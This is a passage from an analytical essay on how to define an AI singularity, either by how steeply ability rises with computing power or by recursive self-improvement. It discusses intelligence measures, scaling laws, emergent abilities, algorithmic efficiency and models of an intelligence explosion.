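Other critics object to the weights even when the reference machine is fixed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting those environments. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the measure gives the simplest problems a very high weight and uses these weights in place of real difficulty. Legg and Hutter agree that complexity and difficulty differ, since a very complex environment can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They keep complexity because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor.

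If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, its weight is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), and progress from random moves to perfect play can't add more than that to Υ through chess itself. An advance that transformed the economy could likewise add very little to Υ if it came from solving complicated, specific problems. Under the compute-based definition, M(C) would then look flat despite the economic change.

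### Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

More computing power directly increases speed, so the shape of M(C) also depends on whether speed counts as intelligence. Hutter considers an agent interacting with an environment. If both run ten times faster, their exchanges stay the same, and nobody could notice the change without an outside clock. The same is true of a simulated society that speeds up uniformly. If only the agent runs faster, it has more time to think about each observation. Its decisions should improve, although there may be a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from a fixed amount of information. If only the environment runs faster, the agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Up to a point, this can also improve decisions, as it might for a person whose slow colleagues began to answer at once.

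Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always respond identically is more intelligent. On the Legg-Hutter measure it isn't, because the environment waits for each action, so both programs earn the same rewards.

A score with deadlines gives a different answer. Suppose that a chess program needs 10^15 operations to find a good move and is useless if it stops early. With 100 seconds per move, it needs a computer that performs 10^13 operations per second. With 1,000 seconds, it needs only 10^12. If no other program plays nearly as well, M(C) jumps at whichever of these speeds matches the time limit the tournament organisers choose. Markets and opponents set similar deadlines in real life, so it would be artificial to exclude speed altogether. But if the jump moves when the time limit changes, it is partly a result of that limit.

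Speed is also not the whole of intelligence. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why. In a game with a best strategy, players who all play perfectly can differ only in speed and in the information available to them, so a difference in speed between them does not reflect a difference in intelligence.

### Ways to fix the scale

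One way to answer the rescaling objection is to tie the score to outcomes people already count, such as games won, money earned or tasks completed. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum in the Legg-Hutter formula with a finite list of tasks, each weighted by difficulty. Anyone can calculate this score, but how sharply it rises depends on the weights. If the best agent learns one new task between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, the score rises as curve A does when that task has a weight of 2 and jumps as curve B does when the weight is 38.

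Economic output has advantages as a measure, since markets set the weights and output matters in itself. But output also depends on laws, prices and how many copies of an agent are at work, and contests can magnify small differences. Hutter compares this to sport, where a split second decides who wins and the winner takes everything. He suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead on the Υ scale might likewise decide which of them survives. A steep rise in output could therefore come from a gradual rise in ability. Defining the singularity by output is still workable, but it places the singularity where the effects of intelligence rise sharply, even if intelligence itself does not.

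Another option is to adopt a scale by convention, as people do with temperature. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the example of the freezing and boiling points of water, familiar reference points for a scale on which differences are meaningful. Human performance could provide such reference points for intelligence. This depends on the same tasks being hard for people and machines, and the paper cites evidence that their errors are correlated on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. But human reference points are least useful above the human level, where most people expect a singularity to occur.

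*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a scale that doesn't stop there. Its test asks for the next terms of a sequence, and each puzzle's difficulty is measured in bits. Difficulty combines the size of the smallest hint that lets a reference machine solve the puzzle with the logarithm of the number of steps the machine then takes. A blind search through all hints takes twice as much computation for every extra bit, so it gains about 3.3 bits for each factor of ten in computing power, a straight line like curve A. This suggests a non-arbitrary threshold for "sharp": M(C) rises sharply where it gains more than 3.3 bits per factor of ten, because agents are then getting more out of extra computing power than blind search does.

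Hernández-Orallo uses small language models as reference machines, which lets him measure how much the results depend on the choice of machine. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 puzzles passed all his checks, and across twelve models success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. On this scale, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate falls to a third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Phi-4, a reference machine of the same size from another developer, the figures are 97 and 125, so the order of the two models reverses. Some of that difference may be noise, since only 38 puzzles passed the checks with Phi-4. But if the choice of machine can change the ranking, the slope of a curve measured in bits is not yet reliable enough to locate the onset of a sharp rise.

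A more cautious approach is to make only claims that remain true when the scale is changed in permitted ways. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the standard theory, which classifies scales by the changes that preserve their structure. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, so it permits any change that preserves order. An interval scale permits only stretching and shifting, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes don't affect the claim that curve B becomes 19 times as steep, but the claim is meaningless on an ordinal scale. The compute-based definition therefore needs at least an interval scale, and nobody has yet shown that intelligence can be measured on one.

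A ranking of intelligence is still enough for some claims about computing power, because changing the intelligence scale doesn't change how much computing power each agent needs. If a chess program of novice strength needs 10^9 operations per move and one of world-champion strength needs 10^10, the second needs ten times as many on any scale of strength. "Sharp" could then mean that little computing power separates two named agents, such as an average scientist and the best one who ever lived. Whether a rise is sharp may then depend on which pair is chosen. Going from novice to champion could take little extra computing power, while going from champion to perfect play could take more than any computer could provide.

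## What is known about how ability grows with computing power

Researchers have plotted machine ability against computing power for language prediction and for large collections of tests, and over time for chess. On the broadest measures of ability, each tenfold increase in computing power brings a roughly equal gain, as on curve A. Steep rises appear mainly on particular tests. These plots cover only agents that people have built, so they give only a lower limit for the best-possible curve.

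### Chess ratings over thirty years

In a second post for CITP, from January 2018, Felten discusses a graph of the best chess programs' Elo ratings, which rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years from the 1980s. A 100-point lead in Elo rating means an expected score of 64%. Over the same period, computing power grew by about 60% a year, and chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate. Felten concludes that exponential growth in these inputs produced only linear growth in the ratings, and he finds it plausible that designing new machines has the same diminishing returns.

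The graph plots ratings against time, so it doesn't separate the effects of hardware and software. Suppose that ratings rose by 40 points a year while computing power doubled every 18 months. Each doubling would be worth 60 points if hardware caused the whole gain, but only 30 if better algorithms caused half of it. Separating the two effects requires running one program at different speeds, as in the experiment with Stockfish 8. The line is also straight partly because the Elo scale is the logarithm of playing strength.

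The record is evidence against one kind of jump, in which ability suddenly takes off while computing power grows steadily. At 60% a year, computing power grows more than a millionfold in 30 years, and Felten's graph shows no point at which the ratings suddenly sped up. They kept rising at the same rate when programs overtook the human world champion in the middle of that period.

### Scaling laws for prediction error

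Language models allow better experiments than chess history does, because researchers can train one design at many sizes. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score these predictions. If the model is given the words "I really like", its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. The score is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The average score over a text the model hasn't seen is called its loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

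In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as a power of training computation. *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models* gives the relation as

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Kaplan's team put the exponent at about 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, about a million. Later versions of the law add a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would make some errors.

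A power law has no sharp bend, for much the same reason that an exponential has none. Multiplying computing power C by ten multiplies the loss by 0.89 from any starting point, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If intelligence were measured by low loss, a single design that followed this law would have no point at which a singularity began.

The most recent data come from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of these losses by the evaluation group METR, reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year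 afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The horizontal axis is again time, so a fixed scaling law could explain the whole bend, even though it looks like an onset. Raschka wishes that OpenAI had published the same plot against training computation. If OpenAI had increased its pretraining computation by 1.5-fold a year before 2026 and by roughly 18-fold a year since, loss would have started to fall about seven times as fast with no change in the law. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, which makes the slow early growth plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects instead that the bend is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

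Anthropic published its own losses two weeks later, and they don't show a comparable break. The losses listed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, fall by 0.027 a year from March 2023 to June 2024 and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026, even with an unreleased model from November included. The article nevertheless describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. The two companies use different texts, so only the changes within each series are meaningful.

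Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The company's figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 lists them, show how much the second stage can matter:

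| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. So even if loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, ability may not rise smoothly.

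### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then their scores jumped. The paper collects many such cases. If most abilities had jumped at the same amount of computing power, that amount would have been a good candidate for the onset of the singularity.

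Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one of which gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the same models improved smoothly.

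Suppose a model's error rate on each step of a problem halves with every tenfold increase in training computation, and errors on different steps are independent.

| Training computation (operations) | Success on one step | Success on all 10 steps | Success on all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 10^22 | 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 10^23 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 10^24 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
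| 10^25 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |

All three columns describe the same model. As computing power grows, its success on a single step rises by less and less. Success on ten steps starts near zero and rises sharply between 10^21 and 10^23 operations, while success on a hundred steps has barely begun to rise at 10^25.

The reply explains these jumps, but they still matter because users often care about all-or-nothing success. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. But the table also shows why such jumps are poor evidence for a general onset. Each task's jump occurs at a point that depends on the task's length, so a score averaged over tasks of many lengths rises gradually.

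In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tests stays at the level of guessing until pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous scores that give partial credit. In 2025, researchers who trained models with up to 17 billion parameters found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law, as long as training text grows in proportion to model size. They could extrapolate accuracy directly from smaller models, which Wei and colleagues had thought impossible for emergent abilities. The two findings are compatible if only some tests have thresholds.

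It is easier to fit a curve to an existing test than to predict what a better model will be able to do. When OpenAI published its model losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). An important ability could appear further along a smooth loss curve, and nothing in the curve would indicate this beforehand.

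### Computation spent while answering

A finished model can also do better by using more computation on each answer. The simplest way is to try repeatedly. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a checker can recognise a correct answer, 10 attempts succeed about 10% of the time, 100 attempts about 63%, and 1,000 attempts almost always. The success rate rises steeply when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, although the model stays the same. Without a reliable checker, extra attempts help much less, because even if one of them is correct, nobody knows which.

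Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a long chain of intermediate steps. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), which introduced o1, showed that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used for thinking. Accuracy also rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning. Because accuracy must stay between 0 and 100%, it can't follow such a line for long, so the result describes only the middle of the range.

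Thresholds occur here too, as in AISI's simulated cyberattack. The task has so many steps that an agent needs a minimum number of tokens to complete it, however capable the model is. The threshold therefore depends partly on the task.

The rise in ability from GPT-4o to o1 is nearly vertical if C counts only the computing power used for pretraining. It is less steep if C also includes what was used for reinforcement learning and for generating o1's longer answers.

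### Capability indices and task lengths

A single test can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, because weaker models all score near zero and stronger ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. The method assigns a capability to each model and a difficulty to each test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, so steady progress looks like a jump on any single test.

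The paper relates capability, written c here, to training computation F by

c = k ln F + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Epoch AI compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models of one generation share the same training recipe. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Ten times the computation therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points.

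GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. With a slope of 0.168, closing that gap through computation alone would take e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times as much computation. This estimate is very sensitive to the slope, falling to about 190 times at 0.20 and rising to about 6,300 times at 0.12.

Curve A shows ability rising by equal amounts each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor, but the evidence is weaker than the neat formula suggests. The slope is based on twelve models, and Epoch AI expected a straight line before fitting one. The spacing of the scores also depends on the assumed S-shape. Under that assumption, the data determine the scale except for its zero point and unit, as an interval scale requires, but another shape would space the same models differently.

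METR measures ability in a more familiar unit, time. It hired programmers, timed them on a set of tasks, and rated each AI model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 managed tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 managed tasks of about three hours, which are 5,400 times as long. Epoch AI found that its own index predicts these lengths fairly well, with task length proportional to e^(3.69c). The index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length (R² = 0.85).

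Substituting the formula for c makes task length proportional to F^0.62. Ten times the training computation therefore multiplies task length by about 4.2, or by 2.8 to 5.5 across the three slopes. Each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to the index but multiplies task length by a fixed factor, although both describe the same models, so the rescaling problem appears in real data. Neither formula has an onset in the sense of a point where its pattern changes, but anyone who sets a threshold of, say, ten extra hours per tenfold increase will find an onset on the task-length curve.

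The apparent size of an acceleration also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI notes that progress on METR's task-length measure sped up by 40% in 2024, compared with 90% for the capability index.

### Separating computing power from algorithms

Researchers separate the two by estimating how much less computation a newer method needs to reach an old result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training computation. The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates the size of the shift from the same formula. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing by k gives 0.297/0.168 ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, which gives the sixfold annual gain.

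The uncertainty is large because a small change in k has a large effect. The three LLaMA generations imply gains of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. MIRI cites a rate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, from work mostly on pretraining, and its own highest estimate for 2023 to 2025 is sixtyfold. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

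| Annual efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (2012 to 2023) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold (Epoch AI, LLaMA 3.1 slope) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's highest estimate) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

After two years, the lowest and highest rows differ by a factor of 400. The highest row is the most doubtful. A commenter on MIRI's estimate objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less computation without unusual progress.

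Part of the gain comes from better training text rather than from algorithms in the narrow sense. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined each year's published model recipe with each year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better text improved efficiency 12-fold over the whole period and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved it about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

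The figure may be this low partly because the experiment was small in scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in small models. If the trend in their data continued to the scale of the original 2017 transformer, the advantage would reach about 91-fold, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The size of an efficiency gain therefore depends on scale. Epoch AI's formula does not account for this, because it shifts the whole curve by one factor and keeps k fixed.

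According to Epoch AI's numbers, computing power and algorithms contributed about equally to capability growth up to 2025. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 points a year. Better algorithms account for 0.30 of that, and fivefold annual growth in training computation would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. Algorithms seem to have become more important relative to computing power since then. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

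Outsiders typically overestimated how much computation was used to train Claude models. Plots of ability against estimated computation therefore placed those models too far to the right, and so understated how much ability a given amount of computation produced.

Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Some of that money pays for finding the better algorithms that keep each training run small. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. A graph of capability against computation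 per run would then show a vertical line at 10^26, because ability would rise while C stayed constant.

That line would trace the best-known curve moving up over time, but it would show nothing about the slope of the best-possible curve. Algorithmic progress does reveal, after the fact, a minimum gap between the two curves. If a new method reaches last year's best result with a sixth of the computation, then a program that efficient was already possible last year, and the best-known program was using at least six times the computation it needed.

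### Whether computational complexity limits the returns

Some results in computational complexity theory apply to every possible program, including those nobody has written. The theory studies how the number of operations needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a problem of size n takes 2^n operations, ten times the computing power adds only 3.3 to the largest n a machine can handle. If the problem takes n² operations, the largest n becomes 3.2 times as large.

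The writer Ramez Naam argues from such cases that a sudden leap in machine intelligence is unlikely. He expects creating a mind of intelligence 2 to be more than twice as hard as creating one of intelligence 1, and perhaps exponentially harder. His main example is computational chemistry, which is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. If he is right, M(C) flattens or at best rises in small equal steps, so more computing power adds little intelligence.

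The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out the premises of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and rejects nearly all of them. The hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but agents seldom need an exact solution or face the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in the worst case. But programs have solved an instance with 85,900 cities and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Naam himself mentions protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the structures of many proteins accurately without simulating the physics exactly.

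Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. As problems grow, two programs can slow down at the same rate even though one is a thousand times faster at every size. How hard a problem becomes at large sizes therefore doesn't show how far a machine can outperform a person at practical sizes. Chess and Go, for example, are computationally hard in the same formal sense, yet machines play both far better than people do.

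These replies weaken the case for a low ceiling, but they aren't evidence that M(C) has a steep stretch. In the remaining objections, Gwern accepts diminishing returns but denies that they make much difference. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game and, if no games are drawn, a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Small advantages can accumulate in the same way in business or investment, where each gain pays for the next.

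Gwern makes the same point by comparing brains. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and Gwern supposes that each additional neuron brought a smaller improvement than the one before. Humans, unlike cats, still transformed the planet. If machines follow the same pattern, Naam could be right about diminishing returns but wrong about how much would change. There would then be no singularity under the compute-based definition, however large the consequences.

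## Defining the singularity by self-improvement

The best-known definition describes the singularity as an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones. This definition concerns change over time, and it requires a feedback loop in which more intelligence leads to faster gains in intelligence. It doesn't require a steep M(C), because agents on a curve as gentle as curve A could still improve suddenly if they obtained computing power fast enough.

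### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good set out the idea in a 1965 paper, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

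We can reasonably expect at least one step of improvement. If people could build the ultraintelligent machine, the machine, as a better designer, should be able to build a better one, unless no better one is possible. But Good compares the machine with individuals, whereas large teams build AI systems, and a machine could outdo every member of a team without outdoing the team as a whole. An explosion also requires many steps, gains that don't shrink too quickly, and steps that don't take too long. Good doesn't argue in the passage that any of these conditions would hold.

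The philosopher David Chalmers supplied some of the missing steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He writes AI for a machine of at least human intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
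3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise includes the condition that nothing prevents the development it describes. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Engineers can usually refine a program or a training process, whereas human reproduction is not extendible.

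Chalmers supports the third premise by applying the same argument repeatedly. An AI+ is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, including the AI+ itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine. The argument works only if increases in intelligence lead to increases in design ability, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky quotes a 2012 version in which an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that the improved systems can design.

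Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. Intelligence is then 2.6 times the starting level after 10 generations and about 13,800 times after 100. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting level.

Chalmers counts diminishing returns like these among the possible obstacles. He replies that a 10% gain might well lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%, since small differences between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His other structural obstacles are an upper limit on intelligence not far above the human level, and the possibility that people fall just short of the ability needed to start the process. Improvement could also stop because people or machines don't want to continue, because somebody prevents it, or because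 of a disaster or a shortage of resources. Finally, a machine could become ever better at designing machines like itself without becoming better at anything people care about.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky turns the proportionality thesis into a question about how much return an AI gets from investing its thinking. An AI can use its thinking to acquire more hardware, make hardware faster or improve its algorithms, and each of these gives it more thinking to invest. Yudkowsky compares the return to k, the number of new neutrons per neutron in the first nuclear reactor.

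If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI puts work w into improving itself and gains only log(w). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its work and tries again, the total gain is log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds leave it at 6.915. In Yudkowsky's illustration, even millions of machines as able as von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one such machine, and cost more than they are worth.

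If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up without a sudden break. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain. On this view, replacing brains with chips doesn't change the pattern, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of total progress.

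Yudkowsky argues for a k well above 1. People have reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing in almost everything except their own brains, which they couldn't enlarge or speed up, whereas an AI could enlarge or speed up its own mind. He also notes that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that intelligence doesn't become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified".

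As the reactor shows, the speed of an explosion depends on how long each step takes as well as on the return per step. Fermi's pile took two minutes to double its output because 0.6% of its neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a self-improving AI that can rewrite its own software in a day would improve much faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory, even if both get the same return from each step.

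### The feedback equation

The usual mathematical model makes the rate of improvement depend on the present level of intelligence, I:

dI/dt = g × I^r

The constant g sets the overall pace, and r measures the strength of the feedback. This is the equation that Sandberg discusses for knowledge, with r in place of φ, so growth is exponential if r = 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, but it never levels off. A ceiling requires an extra term that is negligible at first and dominates later, such as the −gI²/K in

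dI/dt = gI − gI²/K

which stops growth at I = K. The table starts each curve at I = 1 and sets g to 0.1 a year.

| Rule | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (linear) | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 11 |
| r = 0.5 (quadratic) | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 | 36 |
| r = 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 22,026 |
| r = 1 with a ceiling of 10 | 1.55 | 2.15 | 4.51 | 10 |
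| r = 2 (hyperbolic) | 2.00 | 10.00 | no value | no value |

After five years, all the curves lie between 1.5 and 2, and most of them would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the rate of improvement behaves at every higher level of intelligence, so no measurement over a limited range can prove or exclude it without assuming a form for the equation. Measuring an r above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion.

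The power-law form also leaves out an intermediate case. If the rate of improvement is proportional to I × log(I), intelligence grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on would not lead to a singularity either, because it follows a curve like 2^(t²), which also stays finite.

The equation gives the self-improvement definition a threshold that nobody has to choose, which the compute-based definition lacks. Changing the scale also affects this definition less. If I grows exponentially, log(I) grows linearly, so the value of r depends on the scale. But if I goes to infinity at some date, log(I) goes to infinity at the same date. More generally, *Dynamics* shows that whether there is a literal singularity doesn't depend on which of two scales is used, as long as neither can go to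 infinity without the other.

Some scales fail that test. As an AI's reliability rises to its maximum of 100%, the average time between its errors goes to infinity, so the same machine has a singularity when measured by time between errors but not when measured by reliability. Few people, if any, expect infinite intelligence, so a practical version of the definition still has to specify how long feedback must continue, and how far it must raise intelligence, to count as an explosion.

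### Two years, one year, six months

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky later popularized a version of it. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. AI researchers as able as the engineers then take over the work and run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

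2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the researchers run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and only 1.4 days of the four years remain. The eleventh doubling has to take 17 hours. Designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips in that time seems implausible, even if the thinking took no time.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings then take 3.75 years, as before, and every later one takes three months. Growth is exponential from then on, so computer speed never becomes infinite, but computers are still about a million times as fast after 7.75 years.

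*Dynamics* centres its analysis on the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. Real improvement comes in steps, and a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. In this model, a literal singularity therefore occurs exactly when the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the total gain grows without limit. Large gains per round can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. For example, if generation n takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each machine is 2^I times as intelligent as the previous one, where I is the previous machine's intelligence. But a singularity does occur if generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years, even if each round adds only 1/n to intelligence.

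According to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In the scenario it suggests, growth is at first exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times shrink and growth becomes faster than exponential. This explosion ends when generation times can shrink no further. Growth is then exponential again, but at a machine pace, and eventually levels off.

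Solomonoff's example is a speed explosion, since the researchers get faster but not necessarily more intelligent. It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, each takes 0.75 times as long, and the series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to 8 years. If the work doubles each time, every doubling takes two years, and progress stays exponential at the old rate. If the work triples each time, progress slows down because each doubling takes longer than the one before.

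### Explosions with fixed computing power

AI researchers might also improve software while the number of chips stays the same. *Dynamics* describes a model of this in which C is the computing power devoted to AI research and E is the efficiency of the algorithms. The amount of AI research labour is C × E, because AI systems that are twice as efficient can do twice as much work on the same chips. Efficiency then improves at the rate

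dE/dt = δ × (C × E)^λ × E^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With C fixed, E appears on the right with a total exponent of 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, so does the labour, and research goes 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as fast. If β is 0.3, further progress also becomes 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as hard. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.41/1.23 = 1.15 with every doubling, which leads to an explosion. If β is 0.7, progress becomes 1.62 times as hard and the growth rate falls with every doubling.

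*Dynamics* points out that this is strictly an explosion of labour, since the model multiplies workers without making them more intelligent. The model might underestimate what is possible, because AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. But if C is fixed, the best-possible curve still sets a ceiling.

### Change over time and slope against computing power

The two definitions concern different parts of one sum. On the best-known curve, intelligence grows each year by

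(slope of M per factor of ten) × (factors of ten in computing power added per year) + (gain from better algorithms at fixed computing power)

Under the self-improvement definition, a singularity occurs when intelligence feeds back into the growth of computing power or into the gain from algorithms. This can happen without the sharp rise in slope that defines a compute-based singularity, and that rise can happen without the feedback.

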